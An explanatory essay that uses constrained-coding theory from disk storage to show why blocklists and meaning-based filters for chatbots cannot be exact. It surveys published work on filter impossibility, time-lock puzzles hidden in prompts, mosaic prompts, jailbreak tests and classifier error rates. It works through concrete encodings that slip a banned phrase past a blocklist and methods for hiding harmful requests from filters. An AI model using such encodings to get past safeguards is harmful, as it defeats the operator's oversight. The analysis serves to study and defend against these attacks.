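No block contains 11. A block that ends in 1 leads to state B, where every block starts with 0, so 11 can't occur across a boundary either. Starting in state A, the file 01 10 11 00 becomes 100 010 000 010.

Some blocks have two possible meanings. The block 100, for instance, can stand for 00 or 01, depending on which state the encoder enters next. The next block shows which state that was, because the encoder writes only 100, 001 and 101 in state A and only 010 and 000 in state B. In the example, 010 follows 100, so the encoder must have moved to state B, and 100 stands for 01. The drive can therefore decode with a fixed window of two blocks, as long as the encoder adds one extra block at the end of the file.

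A fixed window also limits the damage from errors. If the drive misreads one symbol, at most two blocks decode wrongly. A decoder that instead tracks the encoder's state from the beginning may have the wrong state after one error and decode everything after it wrongly.

### Splitting states

A general procedure called state splitting, which Adler, Coppersmith and Hassner published in 1983, can produce this table. It starts from the graph of the rule, which has two states for the ban on 11. The state is "after 1" if the last symbol was a 1, and "free" otherwise. The procedure then has four steps:

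1. **Group the symbols.** Each arrow now stands for three symbols. From "free", the blocks 000, 010 and 100 lead back to "free", while 001 and 101 lead to "after 1". From "after 1", the blocks 000 and 010 lead to "free", and 001 leads back to "after 1". A code for two bits needs four arrows from every state, but "free" has five and "after 1" has only three.
2. **Assign weights.** Give each state a whole number so that the weights its arrows lead to add up to at least four times its own weight. Here "free" gets 2 and "after 1" gets 1. The sums are 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8 for "free" and 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 for "after 1", so both meet the condition.
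3. **Split the heavy state.** Divide "free" into two states of weight 1 and share out its arrows so that each half meets the condition. The first half gets 100, 001 and 101, and the second gets 000 and 010. Every arrow that used to lead to "free" becomes two arrows, one to each half.
4. **Trim and merge.** Each half of "free" now has four arrows, and "after 1" has five. Deleting the arrow for 001 from "after 1" leaves it with the same four arrows as the second half, so the two can merge.

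The first half is state A, and the merged state is state B. The designer finishes the code by labeling the four arrows from each state with the four pairs of bits.

A harder rule may need several rounds of splitting. Each split divides a whole-number weight into smaller positive whole numbers, so the process always ends, with every remaining weight equal to 1. Suitable weights exist exactly when the rate is no higher than the capacity.

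### The finite-state coding theorem

The theorem applies to any rule that a finite labeled graph can describe, and to any positive whole numbers p and q. It has three parts:

- If p/q is at most the capacity, a code with finitely many states can turn every p bits into q permitted symbols. A decoder that tracks the state and looks a bounded distance ahead can recover the bits.
- If the rule is also a finite list of forbidden patterns, there is a code whose decoder needs only a fixed window. This is the result of Adler, Coppersmith and Hassner.
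- If p/q is greater than the capacity, no such code exists.

The last part follows from counting. After m steps, the encoder has accepted one of 2^(pm) messages and written qm symbols. Only about 2^(qm × capacity) strings of that length are permitted, so if p/q exceeds the capacity, there are eventually too few strings to give each message its own. In *Finite-State Codes*, Lind and Marcus (2009) state that a code exists for a source with n symbols exactly when the logarithm of n is no greater than the logarithm of the constraint's growth rate.

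Claude Shannon had already proved that no code can exceed the capacity and that codes exist at rates as close to it as desired, but his proof didn't show how to build them. According to *Finite-State Modulation Codes for Data Storage* (Marcus, Siegel and Wolf, 1992), it remained unclear which block sizes were possible, when a fixed-window decoder existed, and whether a code's rate could equal the capacity when the capacity was a rational number. The 1983 paper settled these questions for finite lists of forbidden patterns.

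Rules that need a finite automaton, such as the ban on sending after reading, also have codes with fixed-window decoders at every rate below capacity. At a rate equal to capacity, such a decoder may not exist.

### From disks to blocklists

A blocklist for a language model is a finite list of forbidden patterns, so the theorem applies to it. If the list leaves a positive capacity of C bits per token, a message of B bits fits into a permitted text of about B/C tokens. This holds for messages of any length or content, because the code works on bits and the filter checks only for listed strings.

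A sender can easily encode any message without writing the banned phrase "cut the wire". With the three-word vocabulary, the growth rate of about 2.879 gives a capacity of about 1.53 bits per word. A sender who can accept one bit per word can simply write "the" for 0 and "wire" for 1. The text never contains "cut", so it can't contain the banned phrase.

Suppose the sender and the reader number the words "cut", "the" and "wire" as 00, 01 and 10. The banned phrase "cut the wire" becomes 000110, and the sender writes "the" for each 0 and "wire" for each 1, which gives "the the the wire wire the". An exact filter must pass this text because it contains nothing on the list, and the reader can recover the banned phrase from it.

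A rule has positive capacity whenever some state of its graph has two different routes back to itself. Each time the sender is at that state, they can take one route to send a 0 bit and the other to send a 1 bit. If no state has two routes back, the number of permitted strings grows too slowly with length, and the capacity is zero. For example, with only the symbols 0 and 1, a ban on 10 leaves only strings in which all the 0s come before all the 1s. There are just n + 1 such strings of length n. A sender could still convey something by choosing where the 1s begin, but 20 bits would take over a million symbols.

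It may seem odd that a ban on 10 leaves no capacity while a ban on 11 leaves 0.694. The reason is that 11 can overlap with itself. Chandgotia, Marcus and colleagues (2024), in *Shifts of Finite Type Obtained by Forbidding a Single Pattern*, restate a result of Lind's that covers every case. With n symbols and one banned pattern, the growth rate is the largest solution of

(x − n) φ(x) + 1 = 0

φ(x) records the pattern's overlaps with itself, with a term xⁱ⁻¹ for each i where the pattern's first i symbols match its last i. For 11, this holds for i = 1 and i = 2, so φ(x) = 1 + x, and the equation becomes x² − x − 1 = 0, as before. For 10, it holds only for i = 2, so φ(x) = x, and the equation becomes (x − 1)² = 0, which gives a growth rate of 1 and a logarithm of zero.

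Patterns that overlap with themselves tend to occur in clusters, with longer gaps between the clusters. If a fair coin is flipped repeatedly, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, the first 11 takes six flips on average and the first 10 takes four. More strings therefore avoid 11 than avoid 10.

### What a ban costs

Two symbols are an extreme case, because each pattern then accounts for a large share of all possible strings. For a pattern of k tokens that doesn't overlap with itself, φ(x) = xᵏ⁻¹, and the equation becomes

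xᵏ − n xᵏ⁻¹ + 1 = 0

Rearranging gives n − x = 1/xᵏ⁻¹. If n is large, x is very close to n, so the growth rate falls by about 1/nᵏ⁻¹. The capacity, which is the natural logarithm of the growth rate, therefore falls by about 1/nᵏ nats per token. The probability that k tokens picked at random spell out the pattern is also 1/nᵏ. The estimate is fairly good even for "cut the wire", where n is only 3: it gives 1/27, or 0.037 nats, compared with a true loss of 0.041.

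Lind showed that the loss shrinks exponentially with the pattern's length, even when the pattern overlaps with itself or the text already obeys other bans. If the growth rate before the new ban is λ and the new pattern has length k, then for large enough k the loss lies between two constant multiples of 1/λᵏ. The constants depend on the existing bans but not on the new pattern.

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has a capacity of ln 100,000, or about 11.5 nats per token. If "guaranteed" and "returns" are single tokens, banning "guaranteed returns" reduces this capacity by about 10⁻¹⁰ nats per token.

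To estimate how much 1,000 such bans reduce the information a text can carry, we can draw a graph with one vertex for each token and one arrow for each ordered pair of tokens. Its growth rate is 100,000. A formula in Lind's paper shows that the growth rate initially falls by 1/100,000 for each arrow we delete. Deleting 1,000 of the ten billion arrows therefore lowers it by about 0.01, which reduces the information by about 10⁻⁷ nats per token. A text would need one extra token in every 115 million to carry as much information as before.

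Banning single tokens reduces capacity more, but still too little to matter to a determined sender. Removing half the vocabulary lowers it by ln 2, or 0.69 nats per token, and leaves 10.8. Even a vocabulary of two tokens can carry one bit per token.

An infinite list can also leave plenty of room for messages if most of its patterns are long. *Finding lower bounds on the growth and entropy of subshifts over countable groups* (2022) proves this for lists with at most one pattern of each length. With four symbols and one banned pattern of every length from three up, the growth rate is at least about 3.65, which leaves at least about 1.87 of the original 2 bits per symbol. With two symbols and one banned pattern of every length from ten up, the growth rate is at least about 1.94, which leaves at least about 0.96 of the original 1 bit per symbol.

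### Adding a known decoder to the list

If the operator knows which code a sender is using, the filter can also ban the encoded form of a banned phrase. Suppose the filter bans "cut the wire", and a reader decodes each word separately, replacing "cut" with "the", "the" with "wire" and "wire" with "cut". Only "wire cut the" decodes to "cut the wire", so blocking both phrases stops the banned phrase from getting through openly or in this code.

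The same method works for any decoder with a fixed window. Suppose each decoded token depends on w consecutive tokens of the original, and this window moves one token at a time. A forbidden pattern of k decoded tokens then depends on exactly k + w − 1 consecutive original tokens. There are finitely many runs of that length, so the operator can decode them all and ban those that produce the pattern. A text contains none of these runs if and only if its decoded version doesn't contain the pattern, so the new ban is exact.

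For example, number the words "cut", "the" and "wire" as 0, 1 and 2. A decoder with a window of two adds the numbers of neighboring words, subtracts 3 if the sum is 3 or more, and writes the word with the resulting number. Three texts decode to "cut the wire":

- cut cut the the
- the wire wire cut
- wire the cut wire

In the first text, the sums are 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 2, which give "cut", "the" and "wire". Adding the three texts to the blocklist bans this decoder exactly.

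The new entries are longer than the original phrase, but there are more of them. Each reduces capacity by about 1/81 of a nat, by the estimate for single patterns, so together they reduce it by about 1/27, the same as the original ban. This holds generally for decoders that, like this one, produce every output equally often. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 1,000 two-token patterns, even covering a million such decoders would reduce capacity by only about 0.1 nats out of 11.5, assuming the losses add up.

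Decoders for storage codes usually advance a whole block at a time, so the filter must also track where each block begins. Otherwise it would ban texts that contain the targeted tokens where they don't line up with the blocks. A finite automaton can count positions within a block, so this ban can also be exact.

### Why another decoder remains

Suppose a filter bans a phrase and every string that a listed fixed-window decoder would turn into that phrase. However long the list is, suppose the combined rule still has positive capacity. A finite automaton can enforce the rule, so by the coding theorem there is a code whose outputs all obey it and can be read with a fixed-window decoder. The sender can use this code for any message, including the forbidden phrase, and the filter will pass the result. The code's decoder therefore can't already be on the list. If the operator adds it, the same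 argument gives another code and decoder, as long as the new rule still has positive capacity.

In the three-word vocabulary, for example, banning all six orderings of "cut", "the" and "wire" means that no three consecutive words may all be different. The growth rate falls from 2.879 to 1 + √2, or 2.414, which still leaves a capacity of 1.27 bits per word. The encoded message "the the the wire wire the" still gets through because it uses only two different words.

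Banning every possible decoder at once would block almost everything the chatbot could write. This is true even if the operator bans only the codes that swap one word for another. For any two different words, some such code turns them into the bank's banned phrase, "guaranteed returns", so the filter would have to block every text in which two different words are next to each other, and the chatbot could only repeat a single word.

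With 100,000 tokens, the number of possible swaps has more than 450,000 digits. A filter covering all of them would ban almost everything, even though nobody uses most of those swaps. An operator can reasonably ban a few codes that people are known to use. The ban stays exact for those codes but doesn't protect against new ones.

### What capacity leaves out

Capacity counts all permitted texts equally, though nearly all are gibberish. "The the the wire wire the" gets past a blocklist but would look suspicious to a person, or to a filter that checks for ordinary English. A sender who has to write fluently has far fewer choices. If about 20 tokens were equally plausible at each step, each token could carry log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, instead of the 16.6 bits from a free choice among 100,000 tokens. The text would have to be about four times as long to carry the same message. A ban can also reduce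 capacity by more than the estimate suggests, because "guaranteed returns" is much more common in a bank's fluent text than in random strings of tokens.

The sender and the reader must also share a decoder. This is easy to arrange in a disk drive, because the same company designs both ends. But a customer who receives an encoded answer from the bank's chatbot without the decoding rule learns nothing from it and won't invest money because of it. The theorem is therefore most relevant when the reader wants the hidden message and has agreed on a code with the sender, or can supply one. For harm that depends on an unsuspecting reader, the theorem is less relevant, and the bank should worry more about paraphrase, which requires only a shared language.

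The theorem proves that an encoder exists, but not that a particular language model can run it correctly over a long answer. Codes that come very close to capacity can be complicated, and for some families of rules the weights in the state-splitting method grow exponentially with the number of states. But a sender who accepts a longer text can use a much simpler code, like the one that writes "the" for 0 and "wire" for 1. Occasional mistakes may not matter much, since a fixed-window decoder limits each wrong token's effect to a short stretch of the message.

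### A menu of fixed replies

An operator who wants to limit hidden messages can restrict the chatbot to a menu of fixed replies. If the menu has m replies, each reply can convey only one of m messages, which is at most log₂ m bits. This holds even if the sender and the reader have agreed on a code that the operator has never seen.

If the bank approves 64 replies, each reply sent can carry at most 6 bits, compared with up to about 8,300 for an unrestricted answer of 500 tokens. Spelling out "guaranteed returns" from an alphabet of 26 letters and a space takes about 86 bits, so a hidden code would need 15 replies to convey the phrase. The bank could lower the total by limiting the length of conversations, but customers would then have short conversations as well as answers that may not fit their questions.

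The menu must include everything the customer can observe. If the chatbot can stay silent, there are m + 1 possibilities instead of m. If it can vary how long it waits before answering, the delay can carry extra bits. The bank could prevent this by sending every reply after the same delay.

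## Filters that judge meaning: what has been proved

The bank's filter for "guaranteed returns" checks strings, but the harm comes from what customers understand. A filter that judges meaning, such as a second language model that checks each answer for false promises, could catch unlisted paraphrases and some encodings. But mathematicians have proved that for some policies no filter can be exact.

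### When an exact filter exists

Amer and colleagues treat a language model as a procedure that takes a prompt and a seed and produces a finite text. The seed fixes all the model's random choices. They call the model *full* if every finite string is its output for some prompt and seed. A policy is a set of forbidden texts. A filter is any program that reads a prompt and an output and always reaches a verdict, and it can itself be a language model.

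They prove that if the model is full, an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable. The same condition applies to monitors on actions, and one direction of that proof carries over to filters, because if an algorithm decides the policy, the filter can run it on every output.

For the other direction, suppose we have an exact filter and want to know whether some text w is forbidden. We can rely on the filter only for outputs that the model could produce from the prompt in question, so we need to find a suitable prompt:

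1. Run the model on every pair of a prompt and a seed, in a fixed order, until it produces w. The model is full, so this search always ends.
2. Give the filter that prompt together with w.
3. If the filter blocks w, it is forbidden. If the filter passes w, it is permitted.

This procedure always finishes with the right answer, so the policy is decidable.

If the policy is undecidable, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. Suppose a filter gave the wrong answer for only finitely many texts. We could list those texts in a table and reverse the filter's answer for each one. The corrected filter would decide the policy, which is impossible. A sound filter's only mistakes are permitted texts that it blocks, so it must block infinitely many permitted texts. Similarly, a permissive filter must pass infinitely many forbidden texts.

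Letting a filter make random choices doesn't help either. Amer and colleagues prove that every such filter is wrong at least half the time on some output.

Checking a blocklist is decidable, since a finite automaton can search text for any finite list of phrases. The automaton can also use some context. For example, the bank could forbid "guaranteed" except when the next word is "delivery".

Even for a blocklist, though, no algorithm can take the code of an arbitrary filter and determine whether the filter is sound. This holds for any policy that forbids infinitely many texts, as a ban on "guaranteed returns" does. The bank can still prove that its own three-state machine is sound, but no program can check every filter a supplier might write.

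### Judging what a program does

An operator might want a filter to block any model-written program that deletes the user's files. No filter can block all such programs and no others, because it would have to solve the halting problem, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever stops.

Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm solves the halting problem for every program. If such an algorithm existed, we could write a program D that reads the text of another program and uses the algorithm to check whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If the algorithm's answer is yes, D runs forever, and if the answer is no, D stops. When D receives its own text, it does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts, so the algorithm is wrong about D.

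Suppose we had an exact filter for programs that delete files. Given any program M, we could write a new program that simulates M without carrying out its actions, then deletes the user's files. The new program deletes files if and only if M halts, so the filter would solve the halting problem.

The argument works for other kinds of behavior too. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that any policy that judges programs by the results they return is undecidable if it forbids some programs and permits others. Amer and colleagues prove a version for actions, because a program can do harm without returning a result. They replace the deletion in the argument with the behavior of any forbidden program. This assumes that the policy permits programs that do nothing. If it forbids them, the same proof works with "forbidden" and "permitted" swapped.

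If a program does something harmful, we can find out by running it in isolation for long enough, but until it does, we may not be able to tell whether it ever will.

The operator can avoid the problem by narrowing the policy. To check whether a program deletes files in its first million steps, a filter can run it for a million steps. An exact filter is also possible if the model writes only programs that always finish within a number of steps the filter can compute from their text. Restricting the format of the programs doesn't help if they can still compute everything they could before.

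A ban on false statements can be undecidable too. Amer and colleagues use Gödel's incompleteness theorem to prove that no filter can block every false sentence of ordinary arithmetic and pass every true one. An exact filter is possible if the sentences involve only addition and not multiplication, because an algorithm can then tell which are true.

None of these results settles the bank's case. The closest one shows that no algorithm can determine which messages would lead an idealized reader to a harmful action. This reader carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. Amer and colleagues stress that this is not a theorem about persuasion. The set of texts that would mislead a bank customer isn't well defined until someone specifies which customers count and what it means to mislead them.

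### Encodings and short answers

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, had already used Rice's theorem to argue that filters can't reliably judge the programs a model writes. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and output, so they add an argument about encodings that works for outputs of any length.

Glukhov and colleagues start from the requirement that if a text is forbidden, any encoding of it that the reader can decode should be forbidden too. If the bank doesn't want its chatbot to promise guaranteed returns, it presumably doesn't want the chatbot to make that promise in a cipher to a customer who has the key. Glukhov and colleagues also assume that the model can apply any reversible rule the user describes, and that the filter doesn't know which rules the user knows.

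They prove that under these conditions, the policy must forbid either every text or none. Suppose the bank permits "Our branch opens at nine" and forbids "This fund offers guaranteed returns". A rule that swaps these two sentences and leaves all other texts unchanged is reversible, because applying it twice restores the original text. A customer who knows the rule would decode the sentence about opening hours as the forbidden promise, so the bank must forbid that sentence too. The same argument applies to any other permitted text, so forbidding one text requires forbidding all of them.

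The proof requires only two texts and a rule for swapping them, so it still holds when length is limited, even for a chatbot that could say only "yes" or "no".

The proof is correct, but the rule in it is artificial. A customer who knows the rule already has the wording of the forbidden sentence, and learns only that the chatbot's output stands for it. Glukhov and colleagues point out that users generally don't know in advance which outputs the filter permits, so in practice they would need a general encoding that works without this knowledge. In *Position*, a revised version of the paper, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) note that GPT-4 was already impressive at transforming text this way.

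This result is compatible with the theorem of Amer and colleagues because the two results use different definitions of a policy. Amer and colleagues start from a fixed set of forbidden strings. If outputs have a maximum length, that set is finite, so an algorithm can decide it and an exact filter exists. For Glukhov and colleagues, whether a string is forbidden depends on what its reader can decode.

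If the bank specifies which decoders count, the forbidden set is fixed again and an exact filter is possible, as when we added a known decoder to a blocklist. If every possible decoder counts, the forbidden set contains every text, so an exact filter must block everything. The problem is therefore the requirement, which no useful policy can meet if the reader might know any possible decoding rule.

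A filter can do better if it reads the whole conversation. When a user explains an encoding to the model in the prompt, the filter can read the explanation too. It may still misapply the encoding, but it no longer has to consider every encoding a user might know.

### Harmful wholes from permitted parts

Glukhov and colleagues also describe Mosaic Prompts, in which a user combines several permitted outputs into a forbidden one. A customer could get the word "guaranteed" from one of the chatbot's answers and "returns" from another. In a more serious case, a user could assemble a malicious program from functions that each have ordinary uses, asking for them in separate conversations. The user would need to know how to put the functions together, but might be able to learn that from the model too.

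This argument applies to any filter that judges one output at a time, including one that enforces a blocklist exactly. The filter makes no mistake, because each output it passes is permitted. The operator could forbid all the parts, but this would block many people who want them for ordinary reasons. The operator could also have the filter check everything a user has received, but this would help only if the user got all the parts from the same account.

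Glukhov and colleagues conclude that operators should treat this as a computer security problem and use tools such as access controls and user monitoring. They also consider allowing only outputs that the operator has approved in advance, like the bank's menu of replies.

### Filters that would take too long to run

A policy can be decidable and still be impractical to enforce, because the algorithm that decides it may take too long. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove that this can happen if one-way functions and time-lock puzzles exist, which are both standard assumptions in cryptography. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Time-lock puzzles are quick to create but take a chosen amount of time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

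A well-known time-lock puzzle gives the solver a number r and a number n, where n is the product of two secret primes. The solver must square r a set number of times, keeping only the remainder after division by n at each step. In a toy version with r = 2, n = 77 and ten squarings, the results are

4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16

so the solution is 16. The person who made the puzzle knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Only the remainder of this exponent after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 matters, and that remainder is 4. The solution is therefore 2⁴ = 16. With very large primes, there is no known way to find the answer quickly without knowing the factors, so the solver has to do the squarings one after another.

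**Prompt filters.** Ball and colleagues show how a puzzle could hide a harmful request inside an ordinary-looking prompt. They disguise the puzzle as a string of random bits, then use those bits in place of the random choices used to write an innocent prompt. They also construct a language model that recovers the bits from the prompt, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request. A filter that runs much faster than this model can't solve the puzzle in time or distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

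The theorem requires innocent prompts to be varied enough to hide a puzzle in, so it wouldn't apply to a service that accepts only a few fixed questions. It also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internal workings. Under these conditions, no fast filter can be guaranteed to work for every model. This matters because companies usually filter with models much smaller than the ones they protect. However, the theorem shows only that a model with this weakness could exist, so we can't infer that any particular chatbot solves hidden puzzles.

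**Output filters.** The result for output filters covers even filters that run for longer than the model does. The model hides a puzzle in an ordinary-looking answer. The puzzle is quick to make, but solving it takes exponentially longer than writing the answer. If the puzzle is large enough, a filter that runs for the square or cube of the model's running time would still not have time to solve it.

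To prove this, Ball and colleagues also construct the measure of harm, which rates each answer's harmfulness by the solution to the puzzle in it. An exact filter therefore exists, since it could solve each puzzle and apply the same measure, but it would take far too long to run.

Unlike the encoding argument of Glukhov and colleagues, this construction doesn't require the model and the reader to share a secret, because anyone who spends enough time can solve the puzzle. But it is relevant only when harm is hard to recognize. Ball and colleagues say that an output filter is trivial to build if it is easy to determine whether an answer is harmful. The hard cases they have in mind include a complex business plan whose harmful effects emerge only after someone carries it out. A customer can understand the bank's false promise in seconds, and the theorem gives no reason to think a filter couldn't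 do the same.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, and that auditors should have access to models' internals. The theorems support this if "safe" means the filter comes with a guarantee for every possible model. They don't show that external filters work badly on the models people use.

### How far the proofs reach

Real chatbots have a maximum output length, so they aren't full in the sense of the first theorem. An exact filter for such a chatbot could in principle be a table of its forbidden outputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 500 tokens, so nobody could build the table by brute force. A shorter description of the same filter may or may not exist.

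Amer and colleagues prove that for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can produce the right filter for every maximum length. If one could, we could decide the policy for any text by producing the filter for that text's length and running it. This doesn't show that the filter for any particular length is unavailable or needs a lot of computation.

The theorem is also about how many texts a filter gets wrong, regardless of how often those texts come up. A filter might wrongly block infinitely many texts that no user would ever request. Amer and colleagues show that for any policy and any fixed pattern of use, there is a sound filter that wrongly blocks as small a share of outputs as we like. Suppose a finite set of texts accounts for 99.9 percent of a chatbot's outputs. A filter that passes the permitted texts in this set and blocks everything else is sound, and it wrongly blocks at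 most 0.1 percent of outputs.

This proves that the filter exists but doesn't give a practical design. Someone would have to determine which texts in the set are permitted, and if the policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can do this for every finite set. Long answers also rarely repeat word for word, so an ordinary chatbot would need an enormous set.

A low error rate in ordinary use also reveals little about attackers, who look for the filter's mistakes. Suppose an attacker is behind a fraction α of all uses, gets a forbidden output past the filter with probability σ, and causes a loss of at least λ each time. The expected loss per use is then at least

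α × σ × λ

however rarely the filter errs for everyone else. For example, if one use in 10,000 is an attack, one attack in 100 succeeds, and each success costs a million dollars, the expected loss is at least one dollar per use. For this reason, Amer and colleagues recommend writing a policy about meaning as a tolerated error rate, for a stated pattern of use and a stated kind of attacker, instead of requiring that the system never produce a forbidden output.

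### How often learned filters make mistakes

The proofs don't predict a real filter's error rate, so developers have to measure it. Most filters that judge meaning are classifiers, models trained on labeled examples to sort texts into harmful and harmless.

A classifier's score depends heavily on the test set. *Predict, Don't React* collects published F1 scores for several open classifiers that judge complete answers. Averaged over six test sets, WildGuard scored 81.4 out of 100, Llama Guard 3 scored 70.5 and the newer Llama Guard 4 scored 68.9. Llama Guard 4's scores on individual test sets ranged from 42.5 to 88.9. Developers and test sets may define harm differently, so some of the classifiers' apparent mistakes may be disagreements about the policy.

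Checking an answer repeatedly as it streams makes false alarms more likely. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a filter that checks an answer after each sentence, and it counts a harmless answer as a false alarm if the filter flags it at any point. If each check had an independent 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, a harmless 20-sentence answer would have about a 2 percent chance of being flagged. Real checks aren't independent, since each one covers the earlier sentences again, so the actual increase may be smaller.

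In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six filters against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. They tried ten published kinds of attack on seven language models and found that at least one of the filters could detect nearly all the attacks. They conclude that earlier studies, which tested models without filters, may have overestimated how well the attacks work in practice.

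"At least one filter" is a low bar, though, because one of the six flagged everything. Xin and colleagues also tested the filters on 417 plainly harmful prompts with no jailbreak, and on 417 harmless prompts about the same topics:

| Filter | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
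| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

The results for o3, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2025, are better evidence that filters can stop these attacks. It usually let through less than 5 percent of an attack's attempts, and it passed most of the harmless prompts. But most of the attacks were not designed to evade filters, and Xin and colleagues had a limited budget for trying variations, so an attacker who knew about the filter might do better.

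The harmless prompts, which included requests for a history of bomb technology and a poem about the Holocaust, were unusually difficult, so these false alarm rates are probably higher than in everyday use. Xin and colleagues found that the filters often reacted to words such as "bomb" in harmless contexts. A classifier can therefore make the same kind of mistake as a blocklist, though much less often.

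### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for the classifiers that protect its Claude models. It trains them on examples that a language model generates from written rules about what is allowed. One rule permits help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons.

*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of Anthropic's classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks in tests from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Refusals of harmless queries rose by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that was not statistically significant according to Anthropic's earlier summary, *Constitutional Classifiers*.

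False alarms were far more common close to the forbidden topic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first version, reports that the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in a general exam and 26 percent of those in a much harder one. An average over all users would hide this difference, because most people never ask advanced chemistry questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes while stopping the same share of attacks. This suggests the errors came mostly from the classifiers' limited ability, which developers can improve, rather than from the kind of barrier the theorems describe.

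The first version judged prompts and answers separately, so users could get past it by having the model disguise its answer in a way that made sense only alongside the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced it with a classifier that reads both together. This partly solves the encoding problem, because the classifier can now read the prompt's explanation of the disguise, as the model does.

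Disguises also make the model less capable. Two of the attacks lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions from 74 percent to 49 and 32 percent. Given this difference, Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

Paid attackers tried to get four versions of the system to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

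| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Joint classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Joint, in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The final version needed the least compute to run and had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but testing found too few vulnerabilities to rank the systems with confidence. The final version had one in 198,000 attempts. At the separate classifiers' rate it would have had three or four, so the difference could be luck. The three systems that read the prompt and the answer together had eight in total in about a million attempts, which is better evidence that joint reading helps.

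The refusal rate for the final version comes from a month of real traffic in December 2025, when the system flagged about one query in 2,000. Some of those queries may have been harmful, so the false alarm rate was at most 0.05 percent. This is very low, but it applies only to a narrow policy about weapons. We can't expect the same rate from a filter for misleading financial advice, which would have to judge many more borderline answers.

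The final version of Anthropic's system also uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity as that model writes. The probe screens every conversation and sends about 5.5 percent of them to a larger classifier. The theorems of Ball and colleagues don't cover filters that can read the model's internal activity, but this access doesn't make the system exact.

### Blocking too much on purpose

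An operator who can't avoid mistakes can choose which kind to make more often. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with what it calls a safety margin, a range of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block anyway. A larger margin catches more harmful requests that look innocent but also blocks more legitimate ones.

The margin was especially large for biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch because it considered the model capable of helping someone develop a biological weapon. A less capable model answered the queries that the classifier flagged, so users with harmless questions still got some help. Anthropic later rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, and in August it reported that the classifier was sending about 85 percent fewer queries to the weaker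 model. The classifier still blocked professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can serve medicine or weapons.

The company made the opposite adjustment for computer security. After researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. In the same publication, Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully resistant to jailbreaks.
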